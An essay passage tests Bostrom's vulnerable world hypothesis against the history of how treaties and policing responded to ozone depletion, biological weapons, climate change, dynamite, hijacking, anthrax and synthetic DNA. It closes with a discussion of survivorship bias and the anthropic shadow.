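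The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, when ozone loss had been predicted but not yet measured. Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps at about the same time. Manufacturers could easily switch to other propellants or to pumps. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration and foam, and growing demand for those uses pushed world CFC production up again in the 1980s.

In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention. It set up cooperation on research, observation and scientific assessment (Down To Earth, *World Ozone Day*, 2025), but did not require anyone to cut production of ozone-depleting chemicals. Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, 28 months after that report.

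The ozone hole was a nearly ideal warning shot because it was dramatic and measurable, and it appeared over a continent with almost no inhabitants. But the science was still unsettled when governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Researchers announced the aircraft measurements linking chlorine to the missing ozone only afterward.

### Why the ozone rules worked

A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, made about a quarter. Regulators could therefore control the gases at a few factories rather than police every refrigerator owner. In 1986 DuPont dropped its opposition to international limits. It expected to sell replacements, although these were not yet ready for many uses.

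The Montreal Protocol helped bring about the substitutes for CFCs. Companies had little reason to perfect a more expensive refrigerant until they faced the prospect of a binding limit on CFCs. Electronics firms, which had used CFCs to clean circuit boards, found that they could use water or skip the cleaning altogether. Because the agreement helped create the alternatives that made compliance possible, the case gives stronger support to the objection that the vulnerable world hypothesis holds institutions fixed than it would if those alternatives had already existed.

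The Protocol also made it costly to stay out. Members could not import CFCs from countries that had not joined, and later could not export to them either, so those countries risked losing both customers and suppliers. Poorer countries received ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 richer members set up a fund to pay for their switch to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The Protocol is now one of the few treaties that every country has ratified.

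The first version of the Montreal Protocol was too weak to stop chlorine from building up in the stratosphere. It required industrialized countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. But members could tighten the schedule for chemicals already on the list, and the decision would bind everyone without new ratifications. If they failed to reach consensus, a two-thirds vote was enough. Adding new chemicals still required ratification. In 1990 members agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date forward to 1996.

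According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have declined by about a third since 2000, relative to the levels before the ozone hole. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The next assessment is due at the end of 2026.

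The size of the ozone hole varies with the weather. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that an unusually strong polar vortex made the 2026 hole the seventh largest in 48 years, whereas the previous year's was the fifth smallest since 1992. NASA and NOAA scientists still think the recovery is on track. They estimate that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 levels.

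Negotiators also left a gap by exempting ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products. They assumed that only 0.5 per cent would escape and that use would decline. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) challenges that assumption. According to Down To Earth's summary of the results, *Repair delayed* (2026), use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6 per cent now escapes. If this continues, recovery at middle latitudes could be delayed by six to eleven years. Members know about the gap because scientists keep measuring the air, and can close it if they choose.

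The same measurements can reveal illegal production, because even a factory hidden from inspectors releases gas into the atmosphere. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of CFC-11, which every country should have stopped producing by 2010, had been rising for several years. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese government cracked down, and emissions soon fell.

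### The ban on biological weapons

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological weapons in war, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also banned developing, producing or stockpiling them. President Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969. Some of his advisers thought that biological weapons added little to the strength of a country that had nuclear weapons, but could give poorer states a cheap means of mass killing. The United States therefore gave up little by renouncing them. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

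The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. From 1973 it built up Biopreparat, a network of apparently civilian laboratories, and the whole programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this plausible. A senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989 and described the programme, and President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

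The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak could have served as a warning, as the ozone hole did, but the Soviet government concealed what had happened. A harmful event speeds up a response only if other governments can find out what caused it.

In the 1990s negotiators drafted a protocol to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss violators and expose the secrets of American companies and defence laboratories. The convention's members did not put verification back on the agenda until 2022, when they set up a working group to examine it along with six other topics.

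CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of reports by the arms control observer Richard Guthrie, records that delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5 per cent of a draft report by the end of August 2026. But the group works by consensus, so one country can block the whole text, and the agreed parts would then lapse. Iran and Russia raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States questioned references to "legally-binding" verification. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) adds that states remain divided over export controls on biological materials and equipment. The group has five days of negotiation left, from 7 to 11 December.

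An agreement in December would not start inspections, because members would still have to adopt the recommendations at a conference in 2027, and the draft provides for another group to discuss verification. Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that if the talks fail, the process could collapse and return to where it stood in 2021. Meanwhile, the science is advancing. The group's chair pointed to recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature.

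Guthrie argues that the convention has nevertheless had an underlying success, because biological weapons did not become widespread as many commentators feared. They did not, but it is hard to tell how much of this is due to the convention and how much to most armed forces seeing little use for a weapon that acts slowly and can infect their own side. If better technology made biological weapons more precise, the second explanation would no longer apply, and states would have to rely on a ban they cannot check.

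### From the climate convention to the Paris Agreement

In 1992 governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which committed them to prevent dangerous interference with the climate but set no binding limits on emissions. As in the ozone talks, a general convention came first and a protocol followed. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrialized countries to cut their emissions by an average of about 5 per cent from the 1990 level over the period 2008 to 2012. It did not take effect until 2005. The United States never ratified it, Canada later withdrew, and China and India had no targets.

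In 2015, negotiators tried a different design. Under the Paris Agreement, every country sets its own target, reports on its progress and submits a new target every five years. Countries are legally required to submit a target but not to meet it. These terms made it easy for almost every country to join, but also easy to leave, and the United States left for the second time in January 2026.

The Global Carbon Project, a network of scientists that tracks emissions, estimated that burning fossil fuels and making cement released a record 38 billion tonnes or so of carbon dioxide in 2025, about two-thirds more than in 1992. Late that year, the UN Environment Programme projected that existing policies would lead to about 2.8 degrees Celsius of warming this century. Forecasts made around the time of the Paris talks were higher, so policy and cheaper clean energy have probably reduced the danger,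 but annual emissions are still growing 34 years after the first convention.

The ozone treaty has also helped the climate, because CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 its members amended it to cover hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs but also trap heat. According to the WMO, 164 parties have ratified this amendment, which should avoid up to 0.5 degrees of warming by the end of the century. Institutions built for one danger can therefore sometimes handle part of another, at least when the same companies make the harmful products.

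### Which differences mattered?

Ozone depletion, biological weapons and climate change differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show which difference was decisive. Comparisons between similar cases provide better evidence. Members of the Montreal Protocol agreed that rich countries would end most use of methyl bromide, a pesticide that destroys ozone, by 2005. American strawberry growers had no equally good replacement and obtained exemptions for more than a decade after that date. The treaty and the danger were the same as for CFCs, so the slower phase-out suggests that substitutes matter a great deal.

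Chemical weapons are easier to inspect for than biological weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 created an agency that inspects industrial plants, and by 2023 it had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. Inspectors would learn less from a site visit when looking for biological weapons, because a biological arsenal can start from a small culture grown in the same equipment that makes vaccines, while a chemical arsenal requires tonnes of material. Still, inspections did not stop Syria from using chemical weapons after it joined the convention in 2013.

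CFCs also differ from fossil fuels in how much people gain from using them. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it a fraction of their annual income, but devastates civilization if half the world's population takes it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1 per cent would tempt that many people. Giving up CFC spray cans cost most people far less than that, whereas the energy from fossil fuels is worth far more. In a footnote, he supposes that CFCs had been useful on a far greater scale and had done dramatic but delayed damage to the climate. In that case, governments would still have found the small group of manufacturers easily, but would have had much more trouble closing their factories.

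A country's own gain from acting matters too. In a 2007 article comparing the Montreal and Kyoto protocols, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites an official estimate that the CFC cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it roughly $1.4 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, even if no other country made them. For Kyoto, he cites an estimate of $325 billion in costs to the United States and $12 billion in benefits. These figures are rough, and later research puts the damage from climate change much higher, but they help to explain why the American government led the campaign for the Montreal Protocol and rejected Kyoto.

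### Would a worse danger bring faster agreement?

A worse danger can strengthen both the will to act and, as Bostrom warns, the incentive to break an agreement or stay out of it. Suppose, for example, that a hundred equal countries can each cut emissions at a cost of 1, and each cut prevents damage worth 3, spread evenly over all of them. If every country cuts, each gains 3 − 1 = 2. If one country defects while the others cut, it gains 2.97 and pays nothing, so it is 0.97 better off than if it had cut too.

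Now suppose the climate is twice as sensitive, so that each cut prevents damage worth 6. Universal cooperation is then worth 5 to each country instead of 2, which gives governments much more reason to want a treaty. But each country still gains 0.94 by defecting, down only slightly from 0.97. A country acting purely in its own interest would cut emissions on its own only if each cut prevented damage worth more than 100.

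A danger can also get worse because the harmful activity becomes more attractive. Bostrom mentions more abundant fossil fuels and more expensive clean energy. Suppose the damage then doubles to 6 and the cost of a cut rises from 1 to 4. Cooperation is still worth 2 to each country, but the advantage of defecting is 3.94, about four times as large as before. An agreement is therefore harder to sustain, even though the danger is greater.

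The example leaves out large countries, which capture more of the benefit of their own cuts, and voters who care about other people. It also leaves out penalties. In the original version, a trade restriction that cost every defector more than 0.97 would make cooperation worthwhile, and the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions worked this way. A penalty large enough to offset the value of fossil fuels would cost far more to impose, and importers would suffer along with the country they were punishing. Cheaper substitutes help by lowering the cost of a cut, and the price of solar panels fell by about 90 per cent during the 2010s.

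### When do weapons bans hold?

Banning a weapon can also leave a country that obeys vulnerable to one that cheats. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth conclude from past bans and limits that success depends on how horrible a weapon seems compared with its military value, how clear the rule is, whether states can detect violations, and how many countries must take part. Blinding lasers met most of these conditions. States banned them in 1995, before any army had made wide use of them, and gave up little by doing so.

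In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that inspections thorough enough to reassure a rival may also show the rival where to strike. The Soviet government had a similar worry about the survey in the Baruch Plan. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that agreement is hardest when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is widespread in the economy. Inspectors then have to see a great deal to learn whether anyone is cheating. Air measurements, by contrast, detect violations of the ozone rules without revealing military secrets.

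Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human decisions, fail several of these tests. They are militarily valuable, and the difference between a permitted and a forbidden system may lie in software that outsiders cannot see. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that in November, after more than ten years of discussion, states agreed to spend two years drafting an instrument. They did not agree that it should be legally binding, although 163 states had called in a UN committee for negotiations the month before.

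States that want a ban can go ahead without the reluctant ones, as they did with anti-personnel landmines. Supporters of a ban negotiated the 1997 Ottawa treaty in about a year, without the United States, Russia or China. More than 160 countries joined, and members destroyed tens of millions of mines. But after three years of full-scale war in Ukraine, five members gave notice in 2025 that they would leave. Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland all border Russia, which had never joined, and they decided that they might need the mines.

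## Did policing catch up with weapons that individuals can use?

Arms control treaties restrain governments, but in a Type 1 vulnerability the danger comes from individuals and small groups, so protection depends mainly on police. States have faced smaller versions of this problem before. Dynamite let one person bomb a crowded theatre, a pistol let one passenger take over an airliner, and a few grams of anthrax spores let someone kill strangers by post.

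Governments can guard against such attackers by controlling chokepoints or by using general surveillance. A chokepoint is a step that nearly every attacker has to take and that officials can watch, such as passing through an airport gate or ordering a rare ingredient. General surveillance means watching people wherever they are, because nobody knows who will attack or where. A state can guard several chokepoints and still be in the semi-anarchic default condition, so if guarding chokepoints is enough, the world may not need to leave that condition.

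| Measure | Danger became plain | Measure took effect | Delay | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British law against unexplained possession of explosives | January 1881, bombing in Salford | April 1883 | About 2 years | Arrest of suspects the police already watched |
| Screening of all American airline passengers | 1968, surge in hijackings | January 1973 | About 5 years | Chokepoint |
| FBI checks on American laboratory staff | Autumn 2001, anthrax letters | 2003 | Under 2 years | Chokepoint |
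| Compulsory DNA screening for federally funded American researchers | 2002, synthesis of poliovirus | Due in full in October 2027 | 25 years | Chokepoint |

The first three measures followed actual attacks. DNA screening is an exception, because as far as anyone knows, nobody has yet attacked people with a pathogen built from ordered DNA.

### Dynamite and the anarchists

Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867. It was much more powerful than gunpowder and much safer to handle than pure nitroglycerine, so mines and railways bought it in bulk. Britain licensed explosives factories from 1875, mainly to prevent accidents. In January 1881 Irish republicans began bombing British cities, and an explosion at a barracks in Salford killed a boy. Police found a secret nitroglycerine factory in Birmingham in the spring of 1883, and Parliament passed the Explosive Substances Act within days. Anyone who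 had explosives in suspicious circumstances now had to show a lawful purpose or face up to fourteen years in prison.

The Act let the police arrest people before an explosion, but only if they knew whom to search, so they relied on informers and on a new branch that watched Irish suspects. It did not create a chokepoint, since a bomber could still steal or make dynamite. The bombers carried on until 1885, when they struck the Tower of London and the Houses of Parliament on the same afternoon.

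Anarchists on the Continent took up the same weapon. In November 1893 one of them threw bombs into the audience at Barcelona's opera house and killed about twenty people. The next month another threw a bomb into the French Chamber of Deputies. Within ten days parliament had passed laws against anarchist propaganda, criminal associations and the unexplained possession of explosives.

Countries could pass laws quickly, but anarchists could easily cross borders. In September 1898, an Italian anarchist murdered Empress Elisabeth of Austria in Geneva. Less than three weeks later, the Italian government began to organize an international conference (Deflem, 2005). The conference recommended a bureau to link national police forces "independently of diplomacy", according to *The Anarchism Conference*, a press telegram printed in New Zealand's *Evening Post* that December.

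Binding commitments were harder to get. By early 1904 ten European states had signed an anti-anarchist agreement in St Petersburg, but Britain's long refusal to join seriously undermined it, according to an article in the Austrian archival journal *Mitteilungen des Österreichischen Staatsarchivs* (1980). A lasting police organization came only in 1923, when officials in Vienna founded the International Criminal Police Commission, the forerunner of Interpol. Deflem (2000), in *Bureaucratization and Social Control*, contrasts it with several failures, including a police union of German states that broke up when Prussia and Austria went to war in 1866.

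By 1923 the danger had largely passed. *The International Campaign Against Anarchist Terrorism, 1880–1930s* (Jensen 2009) places the "classic" era of anarchist terrorism between 1880 and the First World War. Police work probably contributed to the decline, but so did the growth of legal trade unions and socialist parties. Repression sometimes provoked further attacks. Émile Henry bombed a Paris café in February 1894, a week after France executed the man who had bombed the Chamber of Deputies.

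Society could also live with unreliable policing and poorly guarded explosives for decades, because each attack did limited damage. By historians' counts, anarchists killed fewer than 200 people outside Russia between 1880 and 1914, and the assassins of presidents and monarchs mostly used knives and pistols. In 1920 a bomb on Wall Street killed 38 people, and investigators never proved who planted it. Even so, the United States did not require explosives dealers to hold federal licences in peacetime until 1970.

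### Hijackers and the airport gate

Landes (1978), in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, counted eight hijackings of American airliners from 1961 to 1967, including failed attempts, and 124 from 1968 to 1972. At first most hijackers wanted to get to Cuba. The Federal Aviation Administration set up a task force in February 1969, but according to Koerner (2013), in *The Skies Belong to Us*, the airlines had enough influence in Washington to block any measure that might inconvenience their customers. The task force therefore looked for a measure most travellers would not notice. Its psychologist studied more than seventy earlier hijackings to find what the hijackers had in common.

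From 1970, airlines used a behavioural profile to choose which passengers to check for weapons, and as many as 1,200 armed marshals flew on selected flights, but the hijackings continued. In November 1972 three men threatened to crash an airliner into a nuclear reactor in Tennessee, and the government then ordered airlines to search every passenger and carry-on bag by 5 January 1973. Much of the delay was political rather than technical, since airlines had already been using weapon detectors on some passengers for more than two years.

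Only eleven hijackings took place between the start of 1973 and the autumn of 1976, an annual rate almost 90 per cent lower than before. But courts had also begun to impose much longer sentences, and in February 1973 Cuba agreed to extradite or punish hijackers. Some people thought hijacking was a fad that would have passed anyway.

Landes tried to separate these causes with regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. He related the number of hijackings in each quarter to the chance of capture, the chance of prison after capture and the length of sentences. About half the quarters had no hijackings, so he had to estimate the chance of capture for those. He also ran the analysis on the number of days and the number of flights between hijackings. In both analyses, hijackings became rarer as capture and punishment became more likely.

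To test the fad theory, he used hijackings in other countries to measure how fashionable the crime was. He estimated that the United States would have had 19 to 23 fewer hijackings if foreign hijackings had been half as common in the peak years, and 68 to 78 fewer if the American chance of capture had been 80 per cent instead of its average of 45. American penalties had no significant effect on hijackings abroad, which is what one would expect if they had deterred American hijackers and not just coincided with a worldwide change in fashion.

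Landes then used the pattern before 1973 to estimate that, without universal screening, there would have been 41 to 60 more hijackings by late 1976 if capture had become no more likely than in 1972. (His conclusion gives the upper figure as 67, but his cost estimates fit 60.) Screening added about $194 million to security costs, or between $3.2 million and $9.3 million for each hijacking it prevented, depending partly on how much of the decline in hijackings was due to the treaty with Cuba. The added cost was about 26 cents per passenger, not counting time spent in queues.

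A much cheaper measure helped against hijackers who escaped by parachute. In late 1971 a man known as D. B. Cooper parachuted from an airliner with $200,000 in ransom money, and the police never found him. Seventeen people attempted similar crimes, and all failed. All the jumps were from two types of aircraft, and a modification to the rear door stopped anyone from opening it in flight.

Deterrence worked on most hijackers because they wanted to escape with their lives. Landes suggests that it also worked on the mentally ill. Courts sent 15 of the 60 hijackers captured before 1973 to mental institutions and 2 of the 12 captured afterwards, so the share who were mentally ill did not rise. Twelve cases are too few to settle the matter. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, Lafree and Piquero, 2005) found that tighter security and tougher laws reduced ordinary hijackings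 worldwide but not those by terrorists.

On 11 September 2001, nineteen men passed through American airport security and hijacked four aircraft, armed with small knives of a kind the rules then allowed. The prospect of capture could not deter people who planned to die within hours, but reinforced cockpit doors can physically stop them. American airlines had fitted these doors by April 2003, once again after the harm was done.

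### Anthrax and the vetting of scientists

In September and October 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians. The letters killed five people and made seventeen others ill. The United States already regulated transfers of the most dangerous pathogens, known as select agents, because in 1995 an extremist had bought plague bacteria by mail order. After the attacks, Congress passed a stricter law in June 2002. From 2003 laboratories had to register their stocks of select agents, and the FBI had to check everyone with access to them.

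These checks might not have stopped the attacker. The FBI concluded that he was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher who had worked at an army laboratory for decades. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone did not prove his guilt. If the FBI was right, the attacker had official permission to handle the spores. Laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents must now also assess whether staff are suitable and watch for later signs of trouble, but this requirement began only in 2013, more than eleven years after the attacks.

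Bostrom points out two remaining gaps. Countries do not coordinate their vetting, and the Biological Weapons Convention does little about this, so an attacker can look for a place with laxer rules. The rules also focus on samples of microorganisms, although the main concern is increasingly the information and technology for making them.

### Screening DNA orders

DNA synthesis shows why the second of these gaps matters. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus from chemically synthesized DNA, without a sample of the virus. In the mid-2000s private developers wrote software to check DNA orders for dangerous sequences, but companies did not have to use it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes American practice since then as a "progression of reactive steps" by companies and the government.

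Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* (2026), explains that voluntary screening of DNA orders is weak because a company that screens carefully can lose sales to a careless competitor. The careful company compares each order with known pathogens and toxins, investigates customers who ask for something suspicious, and sometimes turns them away.

The government began to add pressure in April 2024 with ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which required researchers with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from providers that followed the framework. In May 2025 an executive order told agencies to revise or replace it. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* notes that they published the replacement on 5 November 2026, fifteen months after the deadline. Suppliers will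 need to be certified, verify their customers, and screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has tested. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

The new policy is also meant to restore a chokepoint that benchtop synthesizers are removing by letting laboratories print DNA themselves instead of ordering it. Bostrom suggested that a few closely monitored providers make DNA as a service, rather than letting everyone buy a machine. The American policy permits the machines but requires them to block any job that an approved screener has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use.

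Several experts quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, welcome the policy but see ways around it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that it applies only to new machines, not to the many already in use, and that people can alter pathogens without synthesizing DNA from scratch. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that an attacker could order short fragments from different suppliers and join them. Gammack adds that someone could use AI to redesign a sequence so that it keeps its dangerous function but no longer resembles anything in the databases.

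The largest gap is that the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter in which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in calling for such a law. Congress had not passed such a law when the November policy came out.

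Foreign suppliers are a further problem, but the size of the American market may help. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American purchasing requirements could lead these suppliers to screen without a treaty, because they want American customers. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own measures.

Even wide coverage may leave an attacker with an easy route. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026) proposes that by 2030 more than 80 per cent of providers should screen orders, and that 90 per cent should recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose 80 per cent of providers screen and each of them catches 90 per cent of dangerous orders. An attacker who picks a provider at random has a 72 per cent chance of being caught, but one who knows which providers do not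 screen can order from them and avoid being caught. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want to keep attackers uncertain about which providers might let an order through.

### Have targeted measures been enough?

As individuals gained new means of killing, governments responded with laws against possessing explosives, searches at airports and checks on laboratory staff. No government had to watch everybody all the time. Anarchist bombings died away, hijackings became rare, and attacks with pathogens have remained very rare. A supporter of the fixed-governance objection can infer that if targeted measures have worked against each new weapon so far, they may work against the next ones too, without the world having to leave the default condition.

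Targeted measures also restrict freedom less. Airport security searches innocent passengers too, but the search ends at the gate. Bostrom himself considers such partial measures a prudent place to start.

The history is good evidence that policing adapts, but weaker evidence that policing kept people safe. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had plenty of money and trained scientists, sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo. Nobody fell ill, because the cult had used a harmless vaccine strain. The difficulty of making biological weapons protected the city, not the police. They did not raid the cult until March 1995, two days after it had killed thirteen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway.

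### When the ingredients are everywhere

Bostrom agrees that restrictions on materials work well against some moderately harmful technologies. He argues that they fail when too much of the economy needs the ingredients, or when the ingredients are already widespread by the time someone discovers the dangerous idea. His "easy nukes" scenario would require officials to check everyone who buys glass or batteries, which would be impossible.

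In 1995 Timothy McVeigh killed 168 people in Oklahoma City with a truck bomb made mostly from ammonium nitrate, a common fertilizer. Farmers buy it by the tonne, so it is much harder to control than dynamite. Congress ordered a registration system for buyers and sellers in 2007, and the Department of Homeland Security proposed rules in 2011, but the department had not finished them a decade later. The delay was tolerable only because a truckload of fertilizer is not powerful enough to destroy a city.

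Bostrom also argues that deterrence fails against the apocalyptic residual. Unlike most hijackers of the early 1970s, its members would attack even if they were certain to be caught, so police would have to intercept nearly every attacker who had the worst weapons.

Suppose that the residual contains 8,000 people, each of whom tries once, independently, to release a pathogen that could kill billions. For a 90 per cent chance that none succeeds, the police would have to stop each attempt with a probability of about 99.9987 per cent. If a chokepoint left only 80 of them able to try, the required probability would fall to about 99.87 per cent. That allows a failure rate about a hundred times higher, but the standard is still very high. Passenger screening and the measures that came with it cut hijackings by almost 90 per cent, which counted as a great success because civilization can survive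 a hijacking.

A critic can fairly answer that "easy nukes" are imaginary, and that real weapons of mass destruction have so far required scarce materials, special equipment or rare skill. Bostrom accepts that for the first several years, only experts in a particular type of laboratory might be able to use a new black ball. Closer screening of staff could then reduce the risk while governments prepared something more lasting. But these chokepoints can weaken while governments prepare. American DNA screening will have taken 25 years from the poliovirus experiment to become compulsory even for federally funded researchers, and in that time DNA synthesis has begun to move from a limited number of suppliers onto laboratory benches.

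General surveillance would not necessarily solve the problem either. Bostrom says its feasibility depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether an observer can distinguish them from activities that society wants to allow. Someone wiring glass and metal to a battery might be easy to recognize on camera, but someone growing a dangerous virus may use the same equipment and make many of the same movements as a colleague working on a vaccine.

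## How far can past successes be trusted as a guide?

Governments eventually responded to every danger in the table below, but usually only after people had been hurt, and in half the cases their response is still incomplete.

| Danger | Response time | Harm before the response | What closed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 12 years to the first inspection agency, 27 to limits on long-range missiles | Two cities destroyed; decades of exposure to nuclear war | Not closed; deterrence and scarce fissile material reduce the risk |
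| Ozone depletion | 15 years until the Montreal Protocol took effect, about 26 until ozone-destroying chemicals over Antarctica peaked | A yearly hole over Antarctica; more ultraviolet light at ground level | A binding treaty and affordable substitutes |
| Biological weapons | 50 years to a ban on possession; no inspections yet | Japanese attacks in China in the Second World War; at least 66 deaths at Sverdlovsk | Not closed; most armed forces see little use for them |
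| Climate change | 47 years so far | More than 1 degree Celsius of warming | Not closed; cheaper clean energy has slowed the growth of emissions |
| Dynamite | About 2 years to a British law, decades to lasting police cooperation | Fewer than 200 deaths from anarchist attacks outside Russia | Police work and political change |
| Hijacking | About 5 years | 124 American hijackings and attempts from 1968 to 1972 | Passenger screening, longer sentences and an agreement with Cuba |
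| Anthrax by post | Under 2 years | 5 deaths and 17 illnesses | Checks on laboratory staff, in part |
| Synthetic DNA | 25 years, for federally funded American researchers | No known attack | Not closed; making a pathogen still takes skill |

### Three meanings of "in time"

A response might count as timely if it comes before any harm, before irreversible harm, or before civilizational devastation.

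If governance has to adapt before any harm occurs, nearly every case is a failure. The early ban on blinding lasers is a rare full success, and synthetic DNA is the only danger in the table that governments may still forestall completely. But the fixed-governance objection requires only that institutions change before the worst happens.

Every death is irreversible, so "irreversible harm" is a useful standard only if it means damage that a society cannot repair. Ozone depletion then counts as a success, because the layer is recovering. So do dynamite, hijacking and the anthrax letters. Climate change does not, since much of the carbon dioxide already in the air will stay there for centuries and extinct species will not come back. The nuclear case is mixed, because the superpowers dismantled most of their warheads but nobody can take away the knowledge of how to build the bomb, which nine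 states now have.

Every response so far has come early enough to avoid civilizational devastation, but most of these dangers could not have caused it even without a response. If the United States had never searched airline passengers, hijackers would have killed more people, but they could not have killed 15 per cent of humanity. Bostrom calls even the attacks of 11 September 2001 "insignificantly small-scale" by the standards of his paper. Of the eight dangers, only nuclear weapons have clearly been capable of devastation on that scale, though biological weapons and extreme climate change may be too.

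The choice of cases therefore matters a great deal. Under Laplace's rule of thumb, the chance of failure on the next trial after n successes and no failures is 1/(n + 2). Eight successes give a 10 per cent chance of failure, and one success gives 33 per cent. The rule assumes that the trials are alike and that nothing else is known about them, so neither figure is a serious forecast. But a reader who counts all eight cases as evidence about devastation will be far more confident than one who counts only the nuclear case.

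### Which cases get counted?

Historians usually study a danger because a disaster or a treaty drew attention to it. If a research funder rejects a project that would have led to a new weapon, nobody records a success, so the known cases may make institutions look worse than they are. The known cases may also make institutions look better than they are, because slow and scattered harm attracts less attention. For example, doctors warned about lead in petrol in the 1920s, but the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped only in 2021.

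Societies that fail to adapt may also leave nobody to record the failure. Bostrom finds no clear case of a civilization destroying itself with its own inventions. He mentions Easter Island as a possible local example, but many archaeologists now doubt that its people caused their own collapse. He does think the inventions that let Europeans cross oceans and project force could count as a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. Those peoples had institutions too, and some adapted quickly to horses and guns, but not quickly enough. A list of dangers that modern governments faced leaves out such cases.

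### What does eighty years of survival show?

The record is also short. Bostrom argued in an earlier paper, *Existential Risks* (2002), that humanity probably faced no significant risk to its survival before the mid-twentieth century, apart from a collision with a large asteroid or comet. That leaves about eighty years in which human technology could have caused a disaster on this scale.

If the risk of a devastating nuclear war has been 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting through 80 years without one is 0.99^80, or about 45 per cent, so survival would not be very surprising. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance is 92 per cent. Someone who initially thought these two rates equally likely should now favour the lower one by about two to one. If the rate stays the same, that person should still expect a 23 per cent chance of such a war in the next 80 years.

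Survival is better evidence against a very high risk. If the risk had been 5 per cent a year, the chance of surviving this long would have been less than 2 per cent. The record therefore rules out the most pessimistic views of the nuclear age, but it does not settle the dispute over how much of the outcome was luck. It also reflects only the risk under past conditions, mostly during a contest between two superpowers.

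### The anthropic shadow

Some philosophers think even a much longer record would be misleading. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, point out that nobody can find a past catastrophe that permanently wiped out life on Earth, because nobody would be left to look. They call this region of unobservable events the anthropic shadow and argue that it leads people to underestimate the most destructive risks.

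Their example is a volcanic eruption like that of Toba, in Sumatra, which may have reduced humanity to about a thousand people 74,000 years ago. Let P be the chance of such an eruption in a given period and Q the chance that humanity survives it, and suppose that P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1. Out of 1,000 planets like the Earth, 500 have no eruption. The other 500 have one, and people survive on 50 of them. So 550 planets still have people, and only 50 of those have an eruption in their past:

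P(eruption | survival) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ) = 0.05 / 0.55 ≈ 0.09

Survivors who took 9 per cent for the true risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. If Q is zero, meaning nobody lives through an eruption, every survivor finds no eruptions in the record, however common they are. In that case, Ćirković and colleagues conclude, people "should have no confidence" in estimates based on history.

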